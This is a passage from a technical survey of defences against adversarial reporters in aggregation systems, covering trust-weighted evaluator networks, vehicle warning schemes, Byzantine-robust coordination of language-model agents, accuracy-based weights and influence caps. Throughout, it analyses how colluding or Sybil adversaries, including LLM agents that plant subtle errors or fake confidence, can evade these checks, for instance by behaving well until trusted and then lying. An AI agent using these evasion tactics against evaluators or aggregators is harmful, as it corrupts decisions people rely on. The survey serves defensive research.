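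The fifth evaluator's scores had a correlation of −0.49 with the quality measure, so it tended to score worse answers higher, yet its trust would have risen to the maximum along with the others'. With a midpoint of 0.2, its weight would have fallen slowly, and each fall would have moved the combined score further from the fifth evaluator's score.

In the running example, the rule eventually overcomes liars who report 0. Their deviation starts at 0.56, so they lose trust while the honest reporters gain it, and the estimate passes 0.60 after about ten rounds. But four liars could behave well until everyone had maximum trust, then report 0.10. The average would be 0.58 and their deviation 0.48, so they could usually suppress the alarm and keep their full trust.

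More generally, once everyone is at the maximum, a group of liars that makes up a fraction ρ can hold the estimate up to

*m*ρ / (1 − ρ)

below the honest average without losing trust, where *m* is the midpoint. For ρ = 0.2 this is 0.125 with a midpoint of 0.5, and 0.05 with a midpoint of 0.2. A lower midpoint is safer against liars, but it also takes trust from honest reporters who know something the others don't.

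The network also pays evaluators more when their scores are close to the combined score, which adds to the pressure to conform. An honest evaluator that expects the others to overrate an answer therefore earns more by overrating it too.

### What the evaluator experiment found

Tian and colleagues collected 2,000 answers by having five language models each respond to 400 questions and summarisation tasks. They measured quality by how many words an answer shared with a reference answer. Without attackers, the plain mean of all five evaluators' scores correlated with this measure at 0.581, the trimmed mean at 0.725 and the median at 0.748. The best single evaluator reached 0.754. They report no figure for trust weights without attackers, but saturated weights would give about the same result as the mean.

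For the attack tests, they simulated 5,000 rounds for each setting, with three evaluators drawn at random for each job. Malicious evaluators added random noise, raised every score, lowered every score, or occasionally made a large change in a random direction. The table shows how much the average payment for an answer changed when four of the five evaluators were malicious (ρ = 0.8):

| Attack | Plain mean | Median | Trust weights |
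|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Occasional large changes | −2.2% | −0.8% | −2.2% |
| Lowering every score | −52.1% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
| Raising every score | +39.3% | +44.9% | +39.4% |

Trust weights did no better than the plain mean under any attack. The median did better against the two random attacks and worse against the two coordinated ones. With four malicious evaluators out of five, every draw of three includes at least two of them, so they always control the median. The plain mean does slightly better because it still counts the honest score when there is one. (The trimmed mean matched the median exactly, since dropping the highest and lowest of three scores leaves the middle one.)

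No rule that uses only the scores could have withstood an 80 percent hostile majority, so these figures barely test trust weights at the adversarial fractions that matter in practice. The saturation problem is better evidence against the rule because it doesn't depend on a hostile majority. If honest evaluators agree with one another, an evaluator that subtracts four points from every score has a deviation of at most 0.4, and its trust keeps rising.

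Drawing only three evaluators also weakens the median when adversaries are a minority. If two of the five evaluators are malicious, three of the ten possible draws include both, and they outvote the one honest evaluator.

Tian et al. acknowledge the saturation and the feedback loop. They suggest recalibrating the rule so that ordinary deviations don't keep raising trust, and adding evidence from outside the group, such as occasional tasks with known answers.

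### A better-built version for vehicles

Abasıkeleş-Turgut's vehicle scheme, IPEK, also compares reporters with the group but avoids several of these problems. Witnesses send a central authority trust values for the vehicles that warned them. An attacker can falsify these values too, and a colluding attacker gives its accomplices a value of 1 and honest vehicles 0.

The authority takes the median of the trust values that vehicles report for each target, provided at least three vehicles have rated it. It then calculates how far each rater is from these medians on average, across at least three targets. If this average deviation is *d*, the rater's credibility *c* becomes

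*c* ← 0.5*c* + 0.5 × max(0, 1 − *d*/0.5).

Small deviations can't accumulate into maximum trust under this rule. If a reporter's deviation stays at *d*, its credibility settles at 1 − 2*d*, or at 0 if *d* is above 0.5. For Tian and colleagues' evaluators, the rule would give a credibility of 0.82 to those with a deviation of 0.09 and about 0.57 to the misleading one, which had a deviation of 0.21.

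Averaging across targets also protects honest witnesses. A vehicle that catches one liar will disagree with the others about that liar but usually agree with them about everyone else, while a colluding attacker disagrees with the others about nearly every vehicle it rates.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut proves two limits on a dishonest rater. If a rater's deviation is 0.5 or more in every round, its credibility halves each time, so after five rounds it is about 3 percent of its starting value. A single rating can also move a target's trust at most *w*/2 from the neutral value of 0.5, where *w* is the rater's own trust multiplied by its credibility. A rater with a trust of 0.8 and a credibility of 0.5 has a *w* of 0.4, so its rating alone can move a target's trust only between 0.3 and 0.7. This second limit applies to one rating, and many colluding raters can still do more damage together.

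The simulation had 150 vehicles and 40 recurring events, with ten runs for each setting. Attackers hid real hazards, and in half of the attacks they also falsified their ratings. The next table covers attacks in which a nominal 25 percent of vehicles did both, but only for severe events. One baseline, beta reputation, accumulates positive and negative ratings over time. The other, TCEMD, recalculates trust from scratch each round.

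| Method | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| IPEK | 90% | 8% |
| IPEK without the credibility test | 60% | 43% |
| Beta reputation | 77% | 21% |
| TCEMD | 79% | 39% |

Across all eight attacks with up to 25 percent attackers, IPEK's false positive rate ranged from 0.9 to 15.5 percent, compared with 7.8 to 49.7 percent for beta reputation and 26.0 to 41.4 percent for TCEMD. Beta reputation usually excluded attackers faster than IPEK, but it also produced more false positives.

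The credibility test accounts for most of the method's ability to tell attackers from honest vehicles, and attackers can't easily get around it by lying moderately. When attackers rated honest vehicles 0.2 and accomplices 0.9, their average credibility was 0.53, up from 0.42 when they used 0.1 and 1.0, but the milder ratings also did less harm. At every strength of lying tried, a randomly chosen attacker had a lower trust score than a randomly chosen honest vehicle at least 87 percent of the time. Without the credibility test, this figure fell to 53 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

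IPEK fails suddenly when colluders who falsify their ratings exceed about a third of the vehicles. In 104 runs without exclusions and with attackers making up at most 32 percent of vehicles, attackers never scored better overall than honest vehicles. With exclusions, the average false positive rate was 53 percent when attackers made up 33 to 36 percent of vehicles, and 99 percent when they made up more than 44 percent. Above 44 percent, IPEK excluded almost every honest vehicle and kept nearly all the attackers. Beta reputation also failed, but more gradually.

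It fails even when attackers are fewer than half of all vehicles, because only the vehicles near an event can rate each other. If attackers make up a third of all vehicles and five random vehicles rate a target, attackers outnumber honest raters about 21 percent of the time. When that happens, the median rating comes from an attacker, honest raters lose credibility, and the next round is worse. The evaluator network has the same weakness when it draws only three evaluators.

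When attackers lied about events but rated other vehicles honestly, IPEK caught at least 95 percent of them even when 40 percent of vehicles were attackers, and its false positive rate stayed below 1.4 percent. The one-third limit therefore comes from dishonest ratings.

The method for combining conflicting ratings also affects how the scheme fails. IPEK divides belief about each vehicle into trusted, risky and uncertain, and adds any conflict between ratings to "uncertain". The standard alternative, Dempster's rule, discards the conflict and rescales the rest. Once it assigns all belief to "risky", no later evidence can change the verdict. In the setting of the table above, Dempster's rule had a false positive rate of only 1 percent. But it ranked attackers above honest vehicles in 12 of 120 runs where attackers falsified their ratings and made up a nominal share of up to 30 percent. IPEK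 did so in one of the 120.

These results come from one simulated road network. Abasıkeleş-Turgut also added the credibility test after seeing the scheme fail against corrupted ratings in the same scenario, but did not tune its settings afterwards. An independent test would be more convincing.

### Agents that judge one another's answers

IPEK's witnesses have their own view of the event, which the evaluator network lacks. Language-model agents can similarly read a report and judge whether it is right. If that judgment depends on the report's content, a liar gains nothing merely from having many accomplices who agree.

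*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) offers a partial solution. An agent accepts a witness's testimony about another agent only if it already trusts the witness or the testimony passes a deviation test. An agent gives priority to its own first-hand experience, so false testimony can influence its opinion but not overwhelm it.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* relies on the content of answers. Each agent answers a question, reads its neighbours' answers, and scores them and its own from 0 to 1. It then discards up to three answers that scored lower than its own and writes a new answer using the rest. The agents repeat this six times. With seven agents, that takes 91 model calls per question.

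Most experiments had four strong honest agents, two weak honest agents and one adversary. The comparison method, CP-WBFT, weights answers by the confidence each agent reports, and the adversary always reported full confidence. The table gives the share of questions on which the majority of honest agents ended up correct, with ranges across network layouts. The second column shows how often a strong agent was right before any discussion.

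| Test | Strong agent alone | Judging content | CP-WBFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | 77–81% | 78–79% | 38–49% |
| MATH-500 | 68% | 73–75% | 47–50% |
| AIME 2025 | 74–78% | 77–83% | 0% |
| HMMT-25 | 100% | 93% | 10% |

Judging content worked far better than trusting reported confidence, but CP-WBFT is a weak baseline because it lets a liar set its own weight. The gains over a strong agent working alone were small or absent. The HMMT-25 test had four strong agents and three adversaries, and the strong agents' first answers were all correct. A simple majority vote on all the agents' first answers would have scored 100 percent, so the discussion made the result worse.

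The adversaries were also unsophisticated. They sent unsuitable answers from a weaker model and falsely claimed to be confident in them. An adversary that wrote persuasive wrong answers would be a harder test, because the judge's score is the only defense against them.

In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025), up to nine worker models answer a question, and separate evaluator models score each answer on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. The system takes the geometric median of the evaluators' scores for each answer and picks the answer with the highest result.

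This system was right 71 percent of the time on 100 multiple-choice questions. Jo compared it with systems in which a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it, which scored 64 percent with a two-thirds majority and 50 percent with a simple majority. Jo calculated those two scores without running the votes, by assuming that they would accept an answer about a third or halfway down the ranking, which with nine workers means the fourth or fifth. The comparison therefore mostly shows that highly ranked answers were right more often than lower-ranked ones, which is useful evidence about the evaluators but not much evidence about voting.

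The test of resistance to attack used one question, eight honest evaluators and a growing number of colluders. The colluders gave a bad answer full marks and every honest worker's answer zero. The system chose a correct answer when there were up to six colluders, but chose the bad answer when there were seven.

Seven out of 15 is a minority, but the geometric median can still fail when those seven sets of scores are identical. It stays exactly on them unless the combined pull of the other eight exceeds seven. Each honest evaluator pulls with a strength of one, but their pulls partly cancel if they disagree about which criteria an answer fails, which may have happened here. By Jo's figures, the ordinary median of the total scores would still have ranked the bad answer below the best honest answers, at 39 to their 66.

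### When a judge's own competence helps

The honest evaluators in Jo's example disagreed widely. They scored one wrong answer anywhere from 17 to 94 out of 100, and they ranked another wrong answer above two correct ones. These evaluators were leading models of 2025 judging the work of much smaller ones. Errors would probably have been harder to spot if the models they judged had been as capable as they were.

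In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, judging answers independently protected the strong agents, but the weak agents did better when they followed others. On the 100 MATH problems, the weak agents began with about a quarter of the answers right. Judging answers for themselves raised that to only 26 to 38 percent, although four of the seven agents in each network were right about 80 percent of the time. The weak agents reached 42 to 58 percent under CP-WBFT, which made them follow whichever agents claimed to be confident, even though one of those agents was lying.

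Overconfidence makes this worse, because an agent that is sure of its own wrong answer gives correct answers lower scores and discards them first. The paper lists this as a likely way for the method to fail.

Competence also varies by task. In *PoQ-Judge*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained models to score answers without a reference answer. On 300 test answers, the best judge's scores correlated at 0.747 with the quality measure. The correlation was 0.830 for question answering but only 0.199 for summaries. Part of that drop comes from the measure, since a good summary may share few words with the reference. Even so, an aggregator that relied on the overall figure would give too much weight to the judge's scores for summaries.

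In the same data, an evaluator-agreement score had a correlation of −0.209 with quality, so higher agreement tended to go with lower quality even without an attacker. When Tian and colleagues adjusted the weights using occasional answers of known quality, the weight on agreement fell sharply. Average payments in the simulation didn't improve, however, because the network still based them on the combined score and so kept paying evaluators to agree with one another.

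A judge avoids this circularity if it can check a claim without relying on the other reporters. A vehicle near the accident can do this, as can a model able to verify a proof. Checking is often easier than answering. On MATH-500, weak agents' scores rose from about 43 percent to between 55 and 60 percent when they judged and used their neighbours' answers, so they could apparently recognise some solutions they couldn't find themselves.

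If a reporter sends only a risk estimate, such as 0.70, another agent can compare it with its own estimate or the group's, but it can't examine the reasons behind it. To make that possible, reporters would also have to send evidence, such as a photograph of the road or the transactions that prompted a warning. Adversaries could then fabricate evidence, and the defence would depend on how well the agents judging the reports could detect the fakes.

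Even a good judge can't help if an attacker controls the reports it receives. In the model of Abedini and colleagues, lowering trust in an attacker reduces its influence when all the agents talk to one another. If every message passes through the attacker, lowering trust in it relative to other agents has no effect, because the agents have no one else to listen to.

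## Trust scores based on past accuracy and outside evidence

If an aggregator later learns whether each danger was real, it can score reporters by their accuracy rather than by their agreement with one another. Liars then can't raise their scores by agreeing among themselves, and a reporter who was right when the others were wrong gains trust.

### The ideal weights

Suppose that reporters answer only yes or no, that their errors are independent, and that the aggregator knows each one's error rate *e*, which is the same whether or not there is a danger. If danger and safety are equally likely beforehand, the best rule is a weighted vote in which each reporter has the weight

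log((1 − *e*)/*e*).

This follows from Bayes' rule. A reporter says yes with probability 1 − *e* when there is a danger and *e* when there is none, so a yes multiplies the odds of danger by (1 − *e*)/*e*, and a no divides them by the same amount. With independent reports these factors multiply, so their logarithms add. In natural logarithms, the weights are:

| Error rate | Weight |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.94 |
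| 20% | 1.39 |
| 40% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | −1.39 |
| 95% | −2.94 |

Under the ideal weights, a reporter who is right half the time gets no weight, and a consistent liar gets a negative weight, so each of its answers counts as a vote for the opposite. A reporter who is right 95 percent of the time outweighs seven who are right 60 percent of the time combined. Using accuracy itself as the weight would work poorly, because a reporter who is right half the time would count for more than half as much as one who is right 95 percent of the time.

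If the danger is unlikely to begin with, the aggregator also adds the logarithm of the danger's prior odds. For a danger with a prior probability of 1 percent, the count starts at −4.6. If each reporter has a 20 percent error rate, yeses must then outnumber noes by at least four for danger to be the more likely answer.

Negative weights are risky because a liar can exploit them by telling the truth. *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) advises ignoring any source that is wrong more than half the time instead of reversing its answers. Suppose the 16 honest reporters in the running example answer yes or no and are each right 80 percent of the time, and the aggregator has learned that the four adversaries are wrong 95 percent of the time. If all four adversaries truthfully say yes to a real danger, the aggregator counts their answers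 as 11.8 points of evidence for safety. The honest reports add up to 13.3 points for danger on average, but about 40 percent of the time they total less than 11.8 and the aggregator misses the danger. If it had ignored the four adversaries, it would have missed the danger less than 1 percent of the time.

Ignoring reporters with poor records doesn't stop liars who first build up a good one. If four adversaries are right 95 percent of the time and then all lie about one danger, the totals are the same as before, so the aggregator again misses the danger 40 percent of the time.

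### When the error rates are estimates

In practice, the aggregator has to estimate error rates from past reports. Bai and colleagues call these estimates unbiased if sources rated 70 percent accurate, for example, are right 70 percent of the time on average. They prove that with unbiased estimates, a weighted vote is on average as accurate as the decision-maker expects, no matter how rough the individual estimates are.

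The vote is still less accurate than it would be with the true rates, but the loss has a limit. If *A* is the expected accuracy of the vote, *pᵢ* is the estimated accuracy of source *i* and *δᵢ* is the most by which that estimate can be off, the loss is at most

((1 − *A*)/2) × Σ *δᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*).

One of their examples has four sources with accuracies of 80, 75, 70 and 60 percent, whose weighted vote is right 84.5 percent of the time. If each accuracy estimate can be off by five points, the vote loses at most 5.7 points of accuracy, or 5.0 by a tighter version of the formula. In their simulations, the loss was usually close to zero, because weights affect the verdict only by determining which groups outvote which. In this example, the side with at least two of the three most accurate sources always wins, and small errors in the weights don't change that.

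Bai and colleagues also find that overestimating a source's accuracy tends to do more harm than underestimating it, so an aggregator should use a lower estimate when the accuracy is uncertain.

Adversaries break both assumptions behind these results. An agent that waits to lie until it matters is much less accurate at that point than its record suggests, so the estimate is then badly biased. When four liars collude, the formula counts their reports as four separate confirmations.

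Even honest agents often make errors that are not independent. Wang (2026, *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*) trained five models to detect credit-card fraud, each on a different random 60 percent of the features. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.96, and even the best model missed about 16 percent of the frauds. The models must have missed many of the same frauds, so when all five agree that a payment is safe, that is much weaker evidence than the formula assumes.

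### Capping harm by past help

A different approach is to let reporters earn influence and make sure they can never do more harm than they have done good. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), describe an algorithm of this kind, the Influence Limiter. They designed it for systems that recommend products or articles, but it works for any sequence of predictions whose outcomes later become known:

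1. Reports arrive one at a time, and the system records how much each one changes the prediction.
2. When the outcome arrives, the system works out how much each change reduced or increased the error.
3. It adds up these effects for each reporter, on top of a small starting allowance of *c*/*n*.
4. At the next event, it shrinks the reporter's change until the worst harm it could do is no more than that total.

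Here *n* is the number of fake identities the system must withstand, and *c* is the total damage allowed from them. An aggregator can calculate *n* from the known adversarial fraction. With four adversaries among 20 reporters and *c* = 0.04, each reporter starts with an allowance of 0.01.

Suppose the system measures error as the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for danger and 0 for safety. A new reporter always finds the prediction at 0.50 and wants to raise it to 0.70, and the danger is real every time. Raising the prediction by *x* would add *x* + *x*² to the error if there were no danger, and removes *x* − *x*² if there is one. The first six events go as follows:

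| Event | Allowance before | Prediction after the report | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.510 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.519 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.537 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.570 | 0.065 |
| 5 | 0.140 | 0.624 | 0.109 |
| 6 | 0.249 | 0.700 | 0.160 |

The allowance nearly doubles each time, and by the sixth event the reporter can make its full change. It now has an allowance of 0.409. If it lies about the seventh danger, it can push the prediction from 0.50 to 0.19, which adds 0.409 to the error and uses up the allowance. It will then have made the predictions worse by only 0.01 in total over the seven events, and it can never move a prediction again under that identity.

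Since no identity can do more than *c*/*n* of net damage, *n* identities can do at most *c*. Resnick and Sami's guarantee needs only mild technical assumptions about the attack and none about how many reporters are honest, so unlike the median's, it holds even when half or more of the reporters are adversarial. Their scheme also doesn't reward echoing others, because a report that leaves the prediction unchanged earns nothing. A reporter who wants as much influence as possible does best by reporting honestly.

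Now suppose that established reporters have brought the prediction to 0.70 for a real danger, and four adversaries with new identities try to lower it. Between them they can add 0.04 to the error, which brings the prediction down to 0.64, so the alarm still sounds at 0.60. They would need seven new identities to reach the alarm level. (Three were enough against the plain average.)

The guarantee limits total damage over all events but doesn't protect any single event. Attackers can build up an allowance by telling the truth about potholes, then use it to lie about an accident in a school zone. A reporter with an allowance of 0.409 could lower a correct prediction of 0.70 to 0.29. The aggregator could make this harder by weighting errors by the stakes, so that accurate pothole reports would add very little to a reporter's allowance.

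The algorithm also counts only the immediate effect of a report. A false report may distort how the system interprets later ones, but the algorithm doesn't lower the liar's trust score for that. Resnick and Sami consider this a more serious threat for recommender systems than for prediction markets, because attackers can easily work out how a well-known algorithm will respond to their ratings.

### The price of the cap

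The aggregator can't distinguish an honest new reporter from a dishonest one, so the cap restricts both. Without the cap, the reporter in the table would have reduced error by 0.16 at each event, or 0.80 over the first five. With the cap, it reduced error by 0.24 over those five events, which is 0.56 less.

Protecting against ten times as many identities, with the same total damage, would require a starting allowance of 0.001. The reporter would then wait nine events instead of five before making its full change, and the loss would be 1.09. Because the allowance nearly doubles with each correct report, multiplying *n* by ten adds only a few events to the wait. Resnick and Sami prove that, in general, the information lost from each honest reporter is at most of order log(*n*/*c*).

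They also prove that any method with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, discard information of that order from every honest reporter. Their proof uses attackers who guess at random. Suppose an attacker runs 1,024 identities that each toss a coin to answer yes or no. On average, one of them will get the first ten answers right. An aggregator that gave substantial influence to anyone with ten correct answers would give it to this guesser, so it has to require a longer record from everyone, including honest reporters.

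The more identities there are, the longer a reporter's record of accuracy must be before the aggregator can trust it. Among 1.5 million coin-tossers, about as many as there are agents on Moltbook, one or two would get 20 in a row right by luck. If the number of identities has no limit, no record is long enough, because an attacker can always create enough guessers for one of them to match it. A system that had to withstand unlimited Sybil identities would have to ignore everyone. Scoring reporters on their accuracy can therefore guarantee protection against Sybil identities only if registration is limited.

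### The cost of identifying each liar

It is hard to tell liars from honest reporters who were unlucky. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) studies users who meet in pairs and decide whether to interact. Each user learns only its own payoff, which lies between −*b* and *b* and can be very noisy. In one example, Alice can do Bob a favour that only sometimes benefits him. If Bob reports no benefit, the other users can't tell whether Alice did the favour and it didn't work, Alice never did it, or Bob is lying.

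Christiano compares the honest users' total payoff with what they would have earned by interacting only with one another. Over the first *k* interactions per user, dishonest users can each make any protocol lose on the order of *b*√*k* before it has enough evidence to identify them. After *k* noisy interactions, luck alone can shift a user's total by around *b*√*k*, so a dishonest user who takes about that much looks like an unlucky honest one.

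Ignoring constant factors, the loss per dishonest user is about 10*b* after 100 interactions and 100*b* after 10,000, so the loss per interaction falls from a tenth of *b* to a hundredth. Under Christiano's own protocol, the loss per dishonest user after *k* interactions is of order *b* × *k*^(2/3), or about 22*b* and 464*b* for the same numbers of interactions, again ignoring constant factors. His protocol works with any number of dishonest users, but each new identity an attacker registers adds to the total loss.

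This loss keeps growing with *k*, while the damage under the Influence Limiter never exceeds *c*. The two results are compatible because Christiano's total includes the benefits that honest users give up by being cautious, and his users can learn about a partner only by taking the risk of interacting. An aggregator of risk reports can avoid that risk by recording a newcomer's reports and checking them later without acting on them, but it forgoes any useful information in them until then.

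### Learned scores in recent experiments

Language-model agents have been a natural place to try scores of this kind. In Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, a team of agents answers a series of questions, and each agent starts with a credibility of 0.5. After each question, the team gets a reward between −1 and 1 for the quality of its answer, and every agent's credibility changes as follows:

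credibility ← credibility × (1 + η × contribution × reward),

where η sets the speed of learning. A coordinating model sees the credibility scores when it combines the agents' answers. If the agents have talked to one another, a language model reads their discussion and judges how much each contributed. If they haven't, the system can use Shapley values, which measure how much an agent's answer changes the reward on average when it joins each possible group of the others.

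The printed formula can raise a saboteur's credibility when it uses Shapley values. Suppose the team gives a bad answer, the reward is −1, and a saboteur who made the answer worse has a contribution of −0.6. The two minus signs cancel, so with η = 0.1 the saboteur's credibility rises from 0.50 to 0.53. An honest agent with a contribution of 0.2 drops from 0.50 to 0.49. The tests without discussion still showed improvements, so the software may handle the signs differently.

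In the main tests, three of the five agents were adversaries who slipped subtle errors into their answers. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the coordinator with and without credibility scores. With Qwen2.5 agents, the scores raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 65 to 75.5 percent. Across models and tasks, most gains were between 5 and 26 percentage points. The paper's text describes gains for every model and task, but its results include a 7-point loss for Mistral agents arranged in a chain and answering research questions. The scores also can't make up for ability the honest agents lack. Even with the scores, Mistral teams solved only 12 or 13 percent of the mathematics problems.

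The system can cope with an adversarial majority because the reward comes from outside the team, from a stronger model (GPT-4o mini) that graded the final answers. The system treats these grades as correct, so an adversary will gain credibility from errors that are too subtle for the grader to detect.

Wang's experiments use labelled data instead of a judge. The method (which Wang calls VCG, after an auction design) leaves out each model in turn and gives more weight to those whose absence makes the combined prediction worse. In one test, some of ten agents always reported a low probability in order to hide attacks. The table shows the share of real attacks that each method missed:

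| Adversaries out of 10 | Learned weights | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 12.4% | 13.0% |
| 3 | 18.0% | 27.6% | 31.4% |
| 5 | 64.6% | 92.6% | 84.5% |

The learned weights did best throughout, but they had part of their lead even without adversaries. Three adversaries raised the miss rate by 9 points with learned weights, 15 with the median and 18 with the trimmed mean. With five adversaries, none of the methods was usable.

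Learned weights did much better in a second test, on NSL-KDD, a standard network-intrusion dataset. With five adversaries among the ten agents, the weights' miss rate rose only from 1.2 to 1.6 percent, while the median missed 26.8 percent of attacks. Six adversaries who inverted their answers did little more harm, but six who always reported a low probability made every method miss every attack.

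Wang attributes the results to the method giving constant liars almost no weight. That fits the good results but not the bad ones, since liars with no weight should do no harm however many there are. Wang also says the weights in the first test came from honest training data, and weights fixed in advance can't react to an agent that starts lying later. The experiments are decent evidence that labelled data helps against a minority of crude liars, but little evidence that it helps against liars who behave well until the weights are set.

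Wang also describes a version that keeps updating the weights as outcomes arrive. This algorithm updates each weight by the agent's contribution to the group, but Wang's proof covers a rule that uses the agent's own loss. The proof's guarantee that total loss stays close to that of the best fixed weights therefore doesn't carry over to the algorithm as it stands.

### When dangers are rare

All these methods learn from outcomes, and most outcomes an aggregator sees may be uneventful. If so, a liar who wants to hide dangers can build an excellent record by always saying everything is safe.

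Suppose the honest reports in the running example centre on 0.70 when there is a danger and 0.30 when there is none, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Their mean squared error is 0.10 in both cases. A liar who always reports 0 has a squared error of 1 when there is a danger and 0 otherwise, so the liar's mean squared error equals the share of events that are dangerous. If that share is below 10 percent, the liar has a lower error than the honest reporters. At 1 percent, the liar's error is a tenth of theirs. Wang writes that constant low reports get the worst possible score on any reasonable data. That may hold for NSL-KDD, where 48 percent of the records are attacks, but it is wrong when dangers are rare.

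Log-odds weights have the same problem if the aggregator uses overall accuracy. A reporter who never warns of a danger that occurs in 1 percent of events is right 99 percent of the time and gets a weight of 4.6, more than the combined weight of three honest reporters with a 20 percent error rate. Measuring accuracy separately for dangerous and safe events fixes this, but leaves little data on the dangerous ones. An honest reporter who catches 80 percent of dangers would miss three in a row less than 1 percent of the time, so three dangers, or about 300 events, are enough to identify a liar who never warns. Identifying a subtler liar who reports 60 percent of dangers might take around 30 dangers, or 3,000 events.

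Wang's credit-card data shows the effect without any adversaries. Fewer than 1 percent of the transactions are fraudulent, so a sample of 50 contains less than half a fraud on average. With weights learned from 50 transactions, the system missed 23.1 percent of frauds, compared with 20.8 percent for equal weights. Learned weights did better only with samples of 200 or more, and by less than two percentage points. On the intrusion data, where attacks are common, learned weights did better at every sample size.

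The Influence Limiter doesn't reward a liar who always says "safe", because it compares each report with the current prediction. If the prediction is already 0.01, lowering it to 0 reduces the error by only 0.0001. But honest reporters don't earn influence in quiet times either, so they are still capped when the first danger arrives. With a starting allowance of 0.01 each, the 16 honest reporters together could raise the prediction from 0.01 to only 0.40, too low to sound the alarm. They would earn plenty of influence from that event, but only in time for the second danger.

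Acting on a warning can also make it harder to judge whether the warning was correct. If the aggregator closes a road and no accident happens, it may not be able to tell whether the reporters who warned of one were right. An aggregator that treats every averted accident as a false alarm will gradually lower the trust scores of its best reporters. It could instead run drills with known answers, much as Tian and colleagues suggested for evaluators, but these help only if adversaries can't tell a drill from a real event.

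### Evidence that does not come from the reports

Some evidence of a reporter's trustworthiness doesn't require checking its past reports against outcomes. *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* (Yemini, Nedić and colleagues, 2021) considers robots and sensors that communicate by radio. The strength of a radio signal from each direction forms a profile, and messages sent from the same device have very similar profiles. If several supposedly separate robots share a profile, one device is probably faking them. The profile doesn't depend on the messages' content, so an attacker can't evade this check by telling more plausible lies.

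In their model, every message comes with a trust observation α between 0 and 1, which averages above one half for legitimate agents and below one half for malicious ones. A single observation may be quite misleading. The receiver therefore keeps a running sum of α − ½ for each sender and trusts those whose sum is not negative. If a legitimate agent's observations average ½ + *d*, the chance of wrongly distrusting it after *m* observations is at most

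exp(−2*md*²).

The same formula limits the chance of trusting a malicious agent whose observations average ½ − *d*. For *d* = 0.1, that chance is at most 14 percent after 100 observations and at most 1 percent after about 230. For *d* = 0.2, about 58 observations are enough to limit it to 1 percent. To be 99 percent sure of classifying all 20 reporters correctly, the aggregator would need about 380 observations of each at *d* = 0.1, or 95 at *d* = 0.2.

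The aggregator can learn whom to trust before the first danger occurs because every message supplies an observation, including routine ones sent when nothing is wrong. It doesn't need an honest majority to do this. In *Resilient Distributed Optimization for Cyberphysical Systems*, Nedich (2026) simulated 15 legitimate and 30 malicious agents that had to agree on a common value without a central aggregator. A standard method that discards extreme values never reached the right answer. The trust-based method could, and it did better the longer the agents watched one another before exchanging values. The theoretical upper bound on the remaining error shrinks exponentially with this waiting time and grows in proportion to the number of malicious agents.

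A warning system may not have time for a waiting period. Ballotta and Yemini (2024), in *The Role of Confidence for Trust-based Resilient Consensus (Extended Version)*, replace it with gradually increasing confidence. Each agent divides weight between its own initial value and the neighbours it currently trusts. The weight on its own value starts high, while it is likely to misjudge its neighbours, and then decays exponentially. They find that this weight should decay at about the rate at which agents learn to classify their neighbours correctly.

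The decay formula assumes the observations are independent over time, which may be unrealistic. If a wall reflects an honest robot's signal so that it resembles another robot's, the error will recur with every message until one of the robots moves. More observations will then only increase the aggregator's confidence in the wrong answer. Nedich lists dependent observations as an open problem.

Another open problem is that the set of malicious agents can change over time, and the running sum responds slowly because it gives old observations full weight. After 200 observations at *d* = 0.1, an honest agent's sum is about 20. If an attacker then takes over the agent and its observations start to average 0.4, the sum will take about 200 more observations to fall below zero, and the aggregator will trust the attacker until then. Giving old observations less weight would reveal the change sooner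 but cause more mistakes about the other agents.

Radio profiles also show only whether a sender is a separate device, so a single liar with its own transmitter would pass. Software agents have no such physical signal. The closest substitutes, such as verified owners or separate funding sources, show who is behind a report but not whether it is true.

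## Flagging adversaries and the cost of false flags

An aggregator can use trust scores as weights, or it can choose a threshold τ and remove every reporter who scores below it. Removing these reporters flags them as adversarial, though some of them will be honest.

Suppose there are *N* reporters. Of the ρ*N* adversaries, the threshold flags a share TPR and leaves ρ*N*(1 − TPR). Of the (1 − ρ)*N* honest reporters, it leaves (1 − ρ)*N*(1 − FPR). If everyone who remains has the same weight, *N* cancels and the adversaries' weight share is

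*s* = ρ(1 − TPR) / (ρ(1 − TPR) + (1 − ρ)(1 − FPR)).

This is the earlier formula for the weight share, with *r* equal to (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR).

You et al. report a TPR of 72 percent and give two figures for the FPR, under 8 percent and 5 percent. At ρ = 0.2, removal with a TPR of 72 percent and an FPR of 8 percent leaves the adversaries with 0.056/0.792, or 7.1 percent, of the weight, so δ is about 0.65. An FPR of 5 percent would make δ 0.66, so the discrepancy hardly affects the estimate. In the running example, the expected estimate rises from 0.56 to 0.65 and the alarm sounds.

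That is an average, and with four adversaries the result depends heavily on how many go unflagged. If the scorer flags or misses each one independently, the aggregator misses the danger about 12 percent of the time, mostly when two or three adversaries go unflagged. If the four behave identically and so get identical scores, the scorer flags all of them or none. The aggregator then misses the danger about 28 percent of the time, although the TPR is still 72 percent.

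### Removing reporters or giving them less weight

The same scores can give quite different values of δ depending on how the aggregator uses them. In the stablecoin study, a typical score is 0.85 for a trader and 0.18 for an attacker. If 28 percent of attackers pass as traders, as before, and 8 percent of honest agents look like attackers, removing everyone with the lower score gives the δ of 0.65 above. Using the scores as weights gives attackers a mean weight of 0.37 and honest agents a mean weight of 0.80, and δ is only 0.48. Weighting does worse here because an attacker scored 0.18 still keeps about a fifth of a trader's weight.

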